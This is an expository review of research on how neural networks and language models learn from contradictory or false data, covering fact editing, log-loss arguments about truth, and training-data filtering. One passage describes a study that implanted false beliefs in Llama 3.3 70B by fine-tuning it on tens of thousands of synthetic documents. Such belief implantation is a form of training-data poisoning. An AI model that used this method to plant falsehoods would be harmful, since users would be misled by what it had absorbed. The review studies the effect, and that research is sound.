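People often remember surprising information less well than information that fits what they know, as the simulations might suggest. But van Kesteren, Rijpkema and colleagues (2013) note in *Consolidation Differentially Modulates Schema Effects on Memory for Items and Associations* that studies do not find this consistently. In their experiment, people learned to associate things they saw with things they touched. The benefit of a good fit differed between memory for single items and memory for associations, and it changed as the memories consolidated.

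People can remember a surprising event well even though the neocortex learns from it slowly. Someone who sees a bird swim underwater may remember the moment vividly but change her beliefs about birds very little. *To update or to create?*, a review of human memory, describes a similar division within the hippocampus, whose rear part may keep the fine details of an event while the front part supports its gist.

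### Contradicting a language model

A language model has no hippocampus, and fine-tuning it (training it further on new text) usually changes the same weights that hold its existing knowledge. Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, tested how much the damage to that knowledge depends on whether new facts contradict old ones.

Clemente and colleagues used three models: GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and GPT-J-6B. They took simple statements, such as "Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue is French", from CounterFact, a dataset of about 17,000 facts with false alternatives to them. For facts that no model could know, they had another language model invent people and places.

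In the first experiment, a model learned 2,000 facts and then 1,000 new ones that did not conflict with them. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-2 small left its accuracy on the old facts at about 93 per cent. Restricting the changes to neurons that earlier training had used least kept that accuracy above 98 per cent, though the model then needed more neurons to learn the new facts.

In the second experiment, a model learned the 2,000 old facts and the 1,000 new ones, and then learned statements that contradicted some or all of the new ones. Clemente and colleagues measured the effect on the old facts, which were unrelated to the contradictions. They also tested ROME and MEMIT, two methods for editing particular facts in a model. Each cell in the table gives the accuracy after 10, 100 and 1,000 contradictory updates.

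| Method | Unrelated old facts | Contradictory new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the whole model | 11%, 24%, 18% | 100%, 100%, 99% |
| Change the 8,000 neurons most relevant to the new facts | 60%, 54%, 20% | 99%, 97%, 100% |
| Change the 8,000 least-used neurons | 91%, 43%, 22% | 2%, 6%, 28% |
| ROME | 89%, 43%, 15% | 24%, 30%, 16% |
| MEMIT | 96%, 98%, 61% | 0%, 0%, 20% |

No method did well at both teaching the contradictory facts and preserving old knowledge. Fine-tuning taught the contradictory facts almost perfectly but destroyed most of the unrelated ones. The methods that protected old knowledge best taught hardly any of the new facts. GPT-2 XL also lost much of its old knowledge, in some cases without learning the contradictory facts, and GPT-J-6B showed the same tendency.

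Clemente and colleagues conclude that neural networks have a fundamental difficulty with contradictions. Some of the damage may have a simpler cause, because whole-model fine-tuning did more harm with 10 contradictory facts than with 100. Training a model repeatedly on 10 sentences could be harmful regardless of their content, and the paper reports no matching test with 10 facts that contradict nothing. Contradictory facts also took twice as many training passes to learn, which gave the old facts more time to decay. However, a large difference between contradictory and non-contradictory facts remained when Clemente and colleagues used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, with the same settings for both.

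Clemente and colleagues did not replay the 2,000 old facts during the updates, so their results show how harmful contradictions can be without replay, the remedy that complementary learning systems theory proposes. The models were small by current standards, and all the facts were short sentences of similar form.

Related studies agree that updates can damage a model, but they don't always agree on why. Clemente and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Li and colleagues in which edits irreversibly damaged a model's knowledge. They also cite a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues that linked the damage to growth in the edited weights and to the complexity of the edit.

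### Exceptions and contradictions

Replay works for the penguin, which is an exception, because "penguins do not fly" is consistent with "robins fly" and a network with enough connections can represent both. A contradiction, however, gives two incompatible answers to the same question. Suppose a model sees "Pluto is a planet" and "Pluto is not a planet" equally often, with nothing to tell the two apart. It minimises its log loss by giving each a probability of one half, and more interleaving cannot improve on that. Replay can still protect unrelated facts, but someone has to decide what to do about the old statement on Pluto.

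Clemente and colleagues suggest keeping both conflicting statements and recording when each applied. When astronomers reclassified Pluto in 2006, people learned that its classification had changed and still remembered that it used to count as a planet. With dates attached, the two statements no longer conflict, so a model could add the second without erasing the first. Clemente and colleagues have not built such a system. Dates would not help with a simple mistake, such as the wrong birthplace for a politician, because the model needs to learn that one of the statements was never true.

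A system of this kind would have to notice a conflict before learning from it. Clemente and colleagues trained simple classifiers to sort statements into familiar, new and conflicting ones. The classifiers used the model's internal activity and its gradients, which show how training on the statement would change the weights. They were right 99.5 per cent of the time for facts the model had learned by fine-tuning and 94.7 per cent for facts from its original training. Guessing would be right about a third of the time. A classifier that used only the model's output probabilities reached 98.3 per cent on facts from the original training.

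These figures probably overstate how well the method would work on ordinary text. The new facts involved invented names and places, which may be easy to recognise, and every statement either conflicted or did not. Clemente and colleagues acknowledge that real conflicts come in degrees and plan to build harder tests.

What a developer does after detecting a conflict matters more than the detection. Clemente and colleagues mention that leaving out conflicting data could speed up training. Such a coherence filter would keep a model that had first learned an error from learning the correction, as happened to the filtering agents in the sprinkler simulations. If the classifier instead sends a conflicting statement to a separate store, the statement can be held there until there is more evidence, and context can be added that would reconcile it with what the model has learned. This would resemble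 the way ECHO keeps rejected data, but the separate store would also protect the network from interference in the meantime.

### The price of gradual learning

In the penguin simulation, a round of focused training presents two examples and an interleaved round presents 34, so each pass over the new facts takes 17 times as much work. Rehearsing only the four known animals would reduce the interleaved round to 18 examples. With a million old facts and no way to tell which are at risk, every pass would require rehearsing all of them.

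Some old examples recur in everyday experience, as robins do, but a learner has to store or reconstruct the others. A network can produce substitutes by answering questions and then train on its own answers. This saves storage, but the network also rehearses any mistakes in those answers.

The fast store needs room for each new item until the slow network has absorbed it, which may take weeks or longer if the item fits poorly with existing knowledge. Until then, the learner can recall the item but can't fully combine it with general knowledge. The delay gives the learner time to discount a false report before it changes much else.

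Replay does not test whether an item is true, however, so a falsehood that the fast store replays often enough will also enter the slow network. Interleaving will even help the network learn it without disrupting related knowledge. The hippocampus can replay some memories more often than others, and extra replay can make up for the rarity of an important event. But a brain that replayed mainly the memories that fit its existing beliefs would be filtering for coherence, even though it had accepted every experience when it happened.

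## Language models trained on contradictory text

Language models learn from text that contradicts itself. *Detecting Corpus-Level Knowledge Inconsistencies in Wikipedia with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that about 3.3 per cent of the facts in Wikipedia conflict with other content there. Training on log loss has no step that selects which side of a conflict to accept before the model learns from the text. Designers may still hope that good prediction favours the truth, because true statements fit together more reliably than errors do.

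### Why training refuses nothing

A language model gives a probability to every token, meaning a word or part of a word, that could come next. To reduce the log loss, the training algorithm changes the weights to make the token that came next in the text more probable. The model calculates a score for each possible token before converting the scores into probabilities. If it gave the token that occurred a probability of p, training pushes up that token's score by an amount proportional to

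push = 1 − p

When a language model trains on a token to which it assigned probability p, the push to raise that token's score is 1 − p. The push is therefore 0.01 for a token assigned a probability of 99 per cent and 0.99 for one assigned 1 per cent. The text that fits worst has the strongest effect, whereas a coherence filter would reject it. The push would be zero only if p were exactly 1, a value that the standard softmax function never gives.

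*Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) points out that training raises the probability of the sentences in the corpus regardless of their content, and usually without information about their source or date. Developers can exclude text from the corpus beforehand, but training has no step for rejecting the text that remains.

### Log loss as the length of a code

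A sender can store a token of probability p in about −log₂ p bits, so the log loss summed over a corpus is the length of a code for it:

code length = Σ −log₂ P(token | earlier tokens)

A Bayesian learner with several hypotheses about the text predicts each token by averaging their predictions, weighted by their current probabilities. It then updates those probabilities by conditioning. Its probability for the whole corpus is the sum of P(h) × P(corpus | h) over all hypotheses h. This sum is at least as large as any one of its terms, so

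code length of the mixture ≤ code length under h + log₂(1 / P(h))

If the best hypothesis had a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, the mixture needs at most 10 more bits to encode a corpus of any length than a learner that used only that hypothesis from the start. If the prior correctly describes how corpora arise, no other prediction method has a shorter expected code.

Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, only approximates an ideal learner, because it adjusts a single set of weights instead of keeping a probability for every hypothesis. The order of the text affects the result, and learning a contradiction can damage unrelated knowledge through interference. Training may go over the same text many times, after which a low loss may only show that the weights have memorised it. A fair measure of code length has to include the bits needed to store the weights, or use the loss on each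 token before the model has trained on it. Gradient descent may also fail to find a regularity that an ideal learner would use.

### Counting the bits in a corpus that is half false

An invented corpus contains 2,000 multiplication problems. Each is given either the right answer or a wrong one by coin toss, so about 1,000 answers are wrong. Each problem has 16 plausible wrong answers, and describing a rule for producing answers takes 200 bits. The table shows how many bits an ideal learner needs for the answers.

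| Wrong answers | Rules | Right or wrong? | Which wrong answer? | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Random | 200 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 6,200 |
| One false rule | 400 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,400 |
| Two false rules, picked at random | 600 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,600 |
| Two false rules, picked by whether the first number is even | 620 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,620 |

Each random error takes 4 bits to encode because the learner cannot predict which of the 16 wrong answers will appear, whereas a false rule takes 200 bits and only has to be encoded once. In a corpus a thousand times larger, random errors would take 4 million bits, while the false rule would still take 200.

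To minimise its log loss, an ideal learner trained on equal numbers of right answers and random errors gives the right answer a probability of 1/2 and each of the 16 wrong answers 1/32. The right answer is then 16 times as probable as any particular wrong one, but no more probable than all the wrong answers together. Raising its probability to 59 per cent would increase the learner's loss by about 0.02 bits per answer. If the errors all follow one false rule instead, the learner gives 1/2 to the right answer and 1/2 to the false one.

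Any preference for truth beyond what the frequencies in the corpus explain would therefore have to come from the limits of a real model. For example, a network might learn the rule for right answers but lack the capacity or training time to learn a thousand unrelated errors.

### Small models and contradictory mathematics

In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Krestnikov (2026) tested this idea on small transformers, the kind of network used in most language models. The figures here come from the latest version of the paper, in which Krestnikov withdraws several claims made in the first.

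The main corpus contains 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation, with step-by-step solutions. Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition, the errors are random slips, such as simplifying 6x + 15 − 4x to 2x + 11. In the other, they follow a coherent false rule, such as always expanding a(b + c) to ab + c.

Krestnikov first relied on pair accuracy, how often a model assigns a higher probability per token to the correct solution than to one wrong solution. With random errors, pair accuracy rose from 65 per cent in a model with 3.5 million parameters to 85 per cent in one with 86 million. When the errors followed the coherent rule, it stayed between 44 and 51 per cent. This looked like a preference for truth that grew with model size and disappeared when the errors were coherent.

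The coding example shows why pair accuracy is misleading. An ideal learner that merely matches frequencies gives 1/2 to the right answer and 1/32 to each random error, so it wins every comparison. The latest version therefore compares the correct solution with every wrong one that the error generator could have produced:

share = P(correct) / [P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible wrong solutions]

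A model that matches frequencies scores exactly 50 per cent on this measure, however many forms the errors take.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, random errors | Share, random errors | Share, coherent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 71.7% | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 84.1% | 31.6% | 45.8% |
| 26 million | 89.2% | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 87.4% | 59.0% | 48.8% |

Only the largest of these models favours the correct solutions, by nine points. The smaller models score below 50 per cent largely because they are bad at mathematics and assign probability to wrong answers that never appeared in the corpus. Even with an error-free corpus, the share for correct solutions to a related set of problems was only 64 per cent in a model with 3.5 million parameters, compared with 99.7 per cent in the largest. The scores for coherent errors are slightly below 50 per cent because the false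 solutions are shorter, and shorter strings tend to be more probable. Among solutions of equal length, the share is between 47 and 49 per cent.

A second corpus, in which each problem has either a right or a wrong solution, gave nearly the same result for the largest model, 59.4 per cent. On this corpus, models with 12 million parameters or more showed the preference. It persisted in the largest model when random errors outnumbered correct solutions. Correct solutions had a share of 36 per cent when they made up only 20 per cent of the corpus. When the errors were coherent, the preference depended on frequency instead. The smallest model preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs when 60 per cent of the solutions followed the false rule, and in 90 per cent of pairs when 80 per cent did.

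### Does compression explain the preference?

If models penalise false systems according to the number of bits needed to encode them, a false system that needs more bits should lose more probability. Krestnikov tested this by replacing one false rule with several, picked at random for each problem. Going from one false rule to two raised pair accuracy from 47 to 79 per cent, but the correct solutions' share of the probability stayed at 48 per cent. Accuracy rose only because the models divided the same amount of probability between two wrong answers.

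In another test, the false rule added a constant from a table of 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries to the first product. A longer table takes more bits to describe, but the share the largest model gave to correct solutions did not rise with table length (56, 52, 53 and 51 per cent). Krestnikov therefore says compression is a possible interpretation, but his experiments do not establish it. The one-entry table is also an exception to his main finding, because it is a single coherent rule and models of every size still favoured the truth. It corrupts one step and leaves the rest of the solution correct, but he has no tested explanation for the difference.

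Predictability seems to matter more than the length of the rule. In models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, correct answers had a share of 55 to 57 per cent against random errors and about 50 per cent against one false rule. In a third condition, the false rule added one of ten constants, depending on the last digit of one number in the problem, and the share of correct answers fell to between 43 and 45 per cent.

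This drop does not mean that the models preferred the false system. In the model with 474 million parameters, the correct answer was still nearly twice as probable as the false answer selected by the digit, and roughly a third of the probability was on other wrong answers. The model may simply have become less sure of its arithmetic, and Krestnikov says his saved results cannot separate the two explanations.

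The experiments also included false answers determined by the remainder after dividing the sum of all the numbers in a problem. An ideal learner could have predicted every error, but none of the models learned the rule through gradient descent, and the correct answers fared about as well as they did against random errors. Whether errors are effectively random for a model therefore depends on what it can learn.

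### The Wikipedia test and the question of scale

Krestnikov also altered 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs. In one version he replaced each name, date or number with a random one of the same type. In the other he replaced each one the same way throughout, so that France always became Japan and Paris always Tokyo. After training on equal amounts of true and altered text, the largest model had a pair accuracy of 71 per cent with random substitutions and 46 per cent with coherent ones.

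He no longer draws any conclusion from the 71 per cent. A typical paragraph has eight substitutions, each with many possible replacements, so a model that matched frequencies would win nearly every comparison without any preference for truth. The 46 per cent is easier to interpret because each paragraph has only one coherent false version. It indicates that a model can retain consistent falsehoods after training on ordinary prose, as well as on mathematics.

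Krestnikov makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger than his. His runs with more than a billion parameters covered less than half of their corpus and used only two random seeds for most conditions. The network's design may matter as well as its size, because the share for correct answers was only 51 per cent in a GPT-2-style model with 413 million parameters but 57 per cent in a newer design of similar size.

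### Choosing the most probable answer

A model can give mostly true answers even if its probabilities show no preference for truth. Developers use a setting called temperature to control how a model chooses among possible tokens. At temperature T, the model raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At temperature 1, the probabilities stay the same, and as T approaches 0, the chance of choosing the most probable token approaches 1.

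In the coding example with random errors, the right answer has a probability of 1/2 and each of the 16 wrong answers has a probability of 1/32. At a temperature of 0.5, the right answer's probability rises to 0.25 / (0.25 + 16 × 1/1,024) = 94 per cent. With one false rule, the right and wrong answers are equally probable at every temperature. Krestnikov's largest models, choosing the most probable token at each step, solved 53 per cent of problems after training on random errors and 36 per cent after training on coherent errors.

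Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained a model on chess games, and at low temperature it sometimes played better than anyone whose games it had learned from. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, trained GPT-2 on text from simulated experts who wrote about a fictional world. With 100 experts who each knew only 20 per cent of the facts and made independent errors, the model answered more than 80 per cent of questions correctly when it chose the most probable answer. At temperature 1, it was about as accurate as the experts.

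The experts' errors cancel because each expert is wrong in a different way. Abreu and colleagues note that real people often share misconceptions, which a vote would not remove. A model can still learn the right answer if people who know a subject write about it more than people who don't. The right answer is then more common in the corpus, so the model is again following frequency.

### Learning to recognise falsehood

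In the coding example, the learner uses 2,000 bits to encode whether each answer is right. If the answers instead came in documents of ten, each either all right or all wrong, the learner would need only one bit for each of the 200 documents. To save the other 1,800 bits, it would have to recognise from the first answer in each document whether the rest are right or wrong.

In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues propose that real text gives models a similar incentive. Their truth co-occurrence hypothesis is that true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. In a set of 2,913 news articles, annotators labelled about 2.1 per cent of event mentions as certainly false. Two mentions from the same article were both false about twice as often as chance would predict.

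This finding is weak evidence about false assertions, because the annotators labeled an event "certainly false" if the text presented it as not having happened. In "The strike did not take place", they would give the strike that label even if the sentence is true. The finding may therefore mainly show that articles differ in how often they report that something did not happen.

The hypothesis is easier to test in an artificial corpus. Ravfogel and colleagues trained a one-layer network on sequences of two statements, each linking a subject to an attribute. With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. When there are many possible attributes, a network that distinguishes true first statements from false ones reduces its average loss on the second attribute by the entropy of whether the sequence is true. This reduction is 1 bit if half the sequences are true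 and 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are.

In the 99 per cent case, the network memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training and then predicted them even after a false statement. Its internal activity began to separate true statements from false ones only after about 7,500 batches. At about the same time, the network lowered the probability it gave to the correct attribute after a false statement.

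For thousands of batches, the false sequences fitted badly with what the network had memorised, but training on them eventually enabled it to recognise falsehood. When Ravfogel and colleagues trained the same kind of network on true sequences alone, the separation between true and false did not emerge. A coherence filter that removed the false sequences after the memorisation stage would probably also have prevented it from emerging.

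The network's ability to detect false statements improved its predictions, because it gave further falsehoods a higher probability after a false statement, but did not make it more truthful. Llama 3 8B, which was trained on ordinary text, behaves similarly. The correct ending of a factual statement was about 4.5 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. Ravfogel and colleagues raised this probability again by shifting the model's internal activity in the direction that distinguishes true statements from false ones.

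"True" in these experiments means only that an attribute is the usual one for its subject in the training data. If a corpus repeated a false attribute more often than the correct one, the same mechanism would treat the correct attribute as the error.

### How models weigh conflicting sources

Early evidence suggested that models use the style of a text as a sign of its reliability. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that models learned facts faster from formal, well-spelled text and favoured those facts when sources conflicted. They traced this preference to features that tended to appear in text that agreed with most of the data. By changing which features went with agreement, they could create new preferences or remove old ones. The models had in effect learned to test whether new text was coherent with the corpus, and this test was only as reliable as the majority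 of the corpus.

*Where Knowledge Collides* (Pham, Borkakoty and Hou, 2026) examines what happens inside a model that has learned two incompatible facts. The researchers trained four models on invented biographies. For 1,000 of the people, a second biography contradicted the first on one point, such as the person's university. They compared each model with a copy trained only on the first version. In GPT-2 XL, certainty about an answer rose through the middle layers in both models, but fell again in roughly the last eight layers of the model trained on contradictions.

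Pham and colleagues then took cases where a model gave the second version and inserted internal activity from the other copy. In the best layer, this switched the answer to the first version in 21 to 67 per cent of cases, depending on the model. For conflicts based on real facts, the figure was 14 to 43 per cent. Pham and colleagues suggest that separate circuits may encode the competing facts. If so, the model has kept both, much as ECHO keeps a claim it rejects, and the conflict affects only its final answer.

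A language model can learn a false claim more firmly when a set of documents supports it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, wrote detailed descriptions of worlds in which certain false claims were true, such as that cakes should be baked at 450 °F instead of 350 °F. For each claim, they generated 40,000 documents consistent with the description and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on them together with 40,000 ordinary web pages. The model applied most of the claims in related tasks and usually maintained them when another model pointed out contradictions. An editing method that inserted each claim as a single sentence was much less effective.

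After training on the false claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, a model used that law to solve physics problems. But it could identify the law as false when Slocum and colleagues asked it to criticise a text containing it. The claim's poor fit with the model's existing knowledge made it less stable, but did not prevent the model from learning it.

Contradictory information can also appear in a model's prompt, where it affects the answer but not the weights. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) reports that models given a coherent but false passage almost always give its answer instead of the one they memorised. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested 13 models on prompts containing conflicting passages and found that they preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating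 the less credible source could reverse this preference, even though copies of one report are not independent evidence.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes handling such conflicts by giving the model an explicit prior for how much to trust the prompt and having it include both answers in its response. This is closer to how a conditioning learner treats a doubtful source, but the result still depends on choosing a sensible prior.

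### What a larger test would need

These experiments do not support the general claim that prediction favours truth. Log loss rewards a model for learning any regularity in its corpus, including a false rule or a tendency for errors to appear together. Truth has an advantage when errors are scattered and the model chooses its most probable answer. It may also have a small additional advantage in the probabilities themselves.

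A better argument for the claim is that a false system must coexist with everything else in the corpus. Someone who always expands a(b + c) to ab + c will get a wrong answer when she checks it by substituting numbers. A learner then needs extra bits to describe when the false rule applies. Krestnikov has some evidence for this. When he added checks that connected the false rules to other calculations, pair accuracy rose from 47 to 71 per cent in the smallest model and from 51 to 61 per cent in the largest. He did not measure the share for these models, so the gain could again result from using pair accuracy as the measure.

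A larger test should therefore vary how often the training text includes facts that contradict a false system, while keeping the system's frequency and style the same. It should score the correct answer against every possible wrong one, which is practical for questions with a short list of options but not for free text. In Krestnikov's test on paragraphs with a single altered name, the list had about 2,800 entries, and even a model trained on unaltered text assigned less than 6 per cent of the probability to the correct name.

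The test would also need models trained on the same questions without errors, to separate a preference for falsehood from ignorance. Recording each answer's probability, not just the ratios, would help for the same reason. Contradictions should be about as common as in real text, since a corpus in which half of all answers are wrong is far from the 3.3 per cent estimated for Wikipedia. The experimenters should also vary whether false statements are scattered or concentrated in particular sources, because a model that can identify an unreliable source has less need to choose between that source's claims and the truth.

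## Filtering training data by how well a model predicts it

Training on log loss does not reject any examples, but engineers often choose training data by checking how well a model already predicts it. This is a coherence filter that uses log loss in place of a measure such as Shogenji's. Such filtering is common enough that researchers have measured its benefits and identified which good examples it discards.

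### Keeping the examples with small losses

Large image collections contain wrong labels, and a big network will eventually memorise them. The small-loss rule is meant to prevent this by training the network only on examples whose labels it already predicts well.

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, train two networks at once. In each batch, each network picks the examples on which its own loss is smallest and passes them to the other network, which trains on them. Two networks tend to make different mistakes, so neither keeps reinforcing its own. The share of each batch that they keep shrinks over the first ten epochs, or passes through the data:

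share kept = 1 − error rate × min(epoch / 10, 1)

The schedule relies on networks learning patterns shared by many examples before they memorise individual ones. Suppose there are ten classes of image, and half of the labels have been replaced at random by one of the other nine. A network that has learned only the general pattern gives the correct label a probability of 1/2 and each wrong label 1/18. With natural logarithms, its loss is 0.69 on a correct label and 2.89 on a wrong one, so the two are easy to separate. If instead 45 per cent of the labels in each class are replaced by the label of one similar class, the losses are 0.60 and 0.80, which are harder to separate. Once the network has memorised all the labels, every loss is near zero and the losses no longer distinguish correct labels from wrong ones.

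Han and colleagues compared their method with others on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The table gives accuracy on correctly labelled test images.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Small-loss, one network | Co-teaching | Correct for the estimated error pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, random | 94% | 97% | 97% | 99% |
| 50%, random | 66% | 90% | 91% | 80% |
| 45%, always the same similar digit | 57% | 81% | 88% | 0.2% |

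When errors are few and random, modelling them works better than filtering, as expected from the arithmetic for the sprinkler agents. But modelling requires the learner to estimate the pattern of errors first, and the method failed completely when 45 per cent of labels were swapped. Co-teaching needs only the error rate, which Han and colleagues supplied. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) reports that small-loss selection is still widely used, and that in practice people have to set the rate by hand, although it is hard to estimate.

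*Handling Label Noise via Instance-Level Difficulty Modeling and Dynamic Optimization* (2025) measured how well loss identifies correctly labelled examples as training continues, using photographs of which 40 per cent had wrong labels. The filter got worse because it missed more good data. At one threshold, it picked out 41 per cent of the correctly labelled examples at epoch 10 but only 18 per cent at epoch 60. Over the same period, the share of its picks that were correctly labelled rose from 62 to 79 per cent.

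### Correct examples that look like mistakes

A correct label can also have a high loss because the network has seen too few examples of its class. In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested Co-teaching on about 7,000 images of skin lesions, in which one of seven classes is much larger than the others. With 20 per cent of the labels wrong, the method discarded every correctly labelled image of two small classes early in training, and its accuracy on those classes was zero. The correct labels in those two classes had higher losses than most of the wrong labels in the dataset.

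Overall accuracy was 73 per cent with the filter, compared with 80 per cent for ordinary training. When half of the labels were wrong, the filter scored 66 per cent and ordinary training 55 per cent, although the filter still did worse on most of the smaller classes. On a nearly balanced set of tissue images with half of the labels wrong, the filter scored 87 per cent and ordinary training 57 per cent. When 90 per cent of the labels were wrong, both methods scored about 15 per cent.

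Overall accuracy can hide the harm that filtering does to rare classes. Li and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Small-Loss*, trained small classifiers on skin images after changing 40 per cent of the labels to similar diagnoses. Co-teaching classified 68 per cent of images correctly but never recognised three of the eight diagnoses. Those three had 253, 253 and 628 training images, while the most common had 6,705. Averaged over the eight diagnoses, Co-teaching correctly identified 35 per cent of cases and ordinary training 54 per cent. The failure is probably self-reinforcing, since a network that never trains on a rare diagnosis will keep giving it a high loss.

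Li and Wang propose another coherence filter, which keeps an example if the classifier's top prediction matches its label. It found 57 per cent of cases on average, and for each diagnosis that Co-teaching missed, it found more than half. Better detection of labelling errors can't fully explain this, because when both methods kept the same number of examples, 82 per cent of those chosen by loss were correctly labelled, against 79 per cent of those chosen by agreement. With clean labels, the new filter scored 66 per cent and ordinary training 68.

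Another fix is to let discarded examples return. *SEI-SHIELD* (2026), a method for identifying radio transmitters from their signals, warns that permanently discarding correct but difficult examples is especially harmful to classes with little data, so it rechecks discarded examples in later rounds. An example returns if the classifier now predicts its label with high confidence, or with moderate confidence when the signal closely resembles others of its class. Rejection is provisional, as in ECHO, but a classifier that never predicts a rare class will not bring back any examples of that class.

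### Choosing web text by perplexity

Web text has no labels to check, so engineers score whole documents by perplexity, which is the exponential of the average log loss per token:

perplexity = exp(total log loss / number of tokens)

A perplexity of 100 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 100 equally probable tokens. The score depends on which model makes the predictions. CCNet, a widely used pipeline from 2020, uses small models that predict each word from the previous four. They were trained on Wikipedia in 48 languages, so text that resembles Wikipedia gets a low perplexity.

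A perplexity filter is good at finding damaged text. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) describes using CCNet models to remove badly scanned documents. The developers examined each collection by hand and set perplexity cut-offs of 2,310 for one and 1,500 for another. They could see what caused high perplexity in their collections, but in mixed web text the cause might equally be a dialect or an unusual subject.

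To find out which text is most useful for training, researchers rank documents by perplexity and train models on different amounts of text from the low, middle or high part of the ranking. *When Less is More* (2023) reports that training on only the middle half improved the trained model's test perplexity by 0.97 per cent over using all the data, and that training on only the middle 30 per cent improved it by 0.80 per cent.

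Some later work follows this advice. *SynthCoder* (2025), a code-completion system, drops the 5 per cent of its examples with the lowest perplexity, which the model has probably mastered, and the 5 per cent with the highest, which are more often faulty. *AutoData* (2026) tests its own method against a standard perplexity filter, which keeps the middle band because the source text has already been heavily filtered.

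A lower test perplexity does not always mean a better model. *DataMan* (2025) compared the perplexity of trained models with their scores on ten tasks. The two matched worst on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, and MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects. Its developers guess that task complexity and a mismatch in subject matter may be the cause.

Some evidence also counts against the middle band. *An Empirical Study on Influence-Based Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) estimated how much each training sample helps a code model with particular tasks. For one set of Java problems, low- and high-perplexity samples looked more useful than those in the middle. For a second set, usefulness rose steadily with perplexity, and for a third it rose and then slowly fell. The differences were tiny, with most averages between −0.0004 and 0, and the study concludes that perplexity is ineffective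 for finding useful samples.

The reference model may also be unreliable on the text that a filter has to judge. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* and replace the model with simple statistics on how common a document's words are. Their filter had the best average score on 20 benchmarks and took less than a thousandth of the time. If word counts do as well, much of the benefit of perplexity filtering may come from removing obvious rubbish, which requires little understanding of the text.

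### When a larger model needs no filter

Removing text also removes whatever was useful in it. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compares 670 million tokens of raw web text with five filtered versions of the same text. The filters check language, repetition and general quality, not perplexity, and the strictest keeps 2.1 per cent of the tokens. Models trained with little computing power did worst on the raw text. But with long enough training, models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the raw text than on any filtered version.

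Mohri and colleagues then added documents with their words in random order. This text looks incoherent but still contains information about which words occur together. The 330-million-parameter model eventually benefited from it, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as ordinary text, and in that case the model's loss was still falling when training stopped. A model with 15 million parameters only got worse. Mohri and colleagues also use a simple mathematical model to show that a large enough network can learn good and bad data separately, while a small one has to mix them, which is a form of interference.

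They estimate that using all of a 240-trillion-token web archive without a filter would become worthwhile at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times their figure for the largest current training runs. Below that scale, filters save computation. Their conclusion also depends on the kind of bad data. Enough fluent documents calling Copenhagen the capital of France would teach a model of any size that falsehood. In a small check of four school and university subjects, web pages supporting the right answers outnumbered those contradicting them by more than ten to one.

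### Reducible loss

A high loss may mean that an example is wrong, that it belongs to a rare class, or that the model has not learned it yet. Mindermann, Brauner and colleagues (2022), in *Prioritized Training on Points that are Learnable, Worth Learning*, separate some of these cases with a second model, trained on data held out from the main model's training:

reducible loss = current model's loss − held-out model's loss

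Consider four invented examples.

| Example | Current loss | Held-out model's loss | Reducible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Mislabelled | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0 |
| New but learnable | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| Correct but rare | 5.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

A small-loss rule keeps only the known example, and the model has almost nothing left to learn from it. A rule that prefers high losses can't separate the mislabelled example from the new one, and neither can a perplexity band, because the two examples have the same perplexity. Selecting by reducible loss picks the new example because other data of the same kind makes its label predictable.

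The formula comes from asking which example would most improve predictions of the held-out data. By Bayes' rule,

log P(held-out | data and example) − log P(held-out | data) = log P(example | data and held-out) − log P(example | data)

The left side is how much the example helps to predict the held-out data. The right side is how much the held-out data helps to predict the example, which equals the model's current loss on the example minus its loss after also learning the held-out data. Each side equals the logarithm of Shogenji's measure for the example and the held-out data, given what the model has already learned. Reducible loss is therefore a coherence test, but it measures coherence with independent data, whereas the small-loss rule measures fit with what the model has already learned. The held-out data makes the new example's label e⁴, or about 55, times as probable.

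Retraining a model for every candidate would take far too much computation, so Mindermann and colleagues train a small model once on held-out data and leave it unchanged. At each step, their method draws a large random batch and trains on the tenth with the highest reducible loss. In a test on handwritten digits, the resulting ranking had a correlation of only 0.51 with a much more exact one, but the method still worked well in practice.

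On Clothing-1M, a set of a million web images with many wrong labels, one network trained with the method reached 69 per cent accuracy in two epochs, while training in random order needed 30 epochs. On a set of small photographs with 10 per cent of labels randomly wrong, the method ended at 91 per cent accuracy and random order at 85 per cent. Choosing the examples with the highest current loss ended at 28 per cent, because it mostly selected images with wrong labels.

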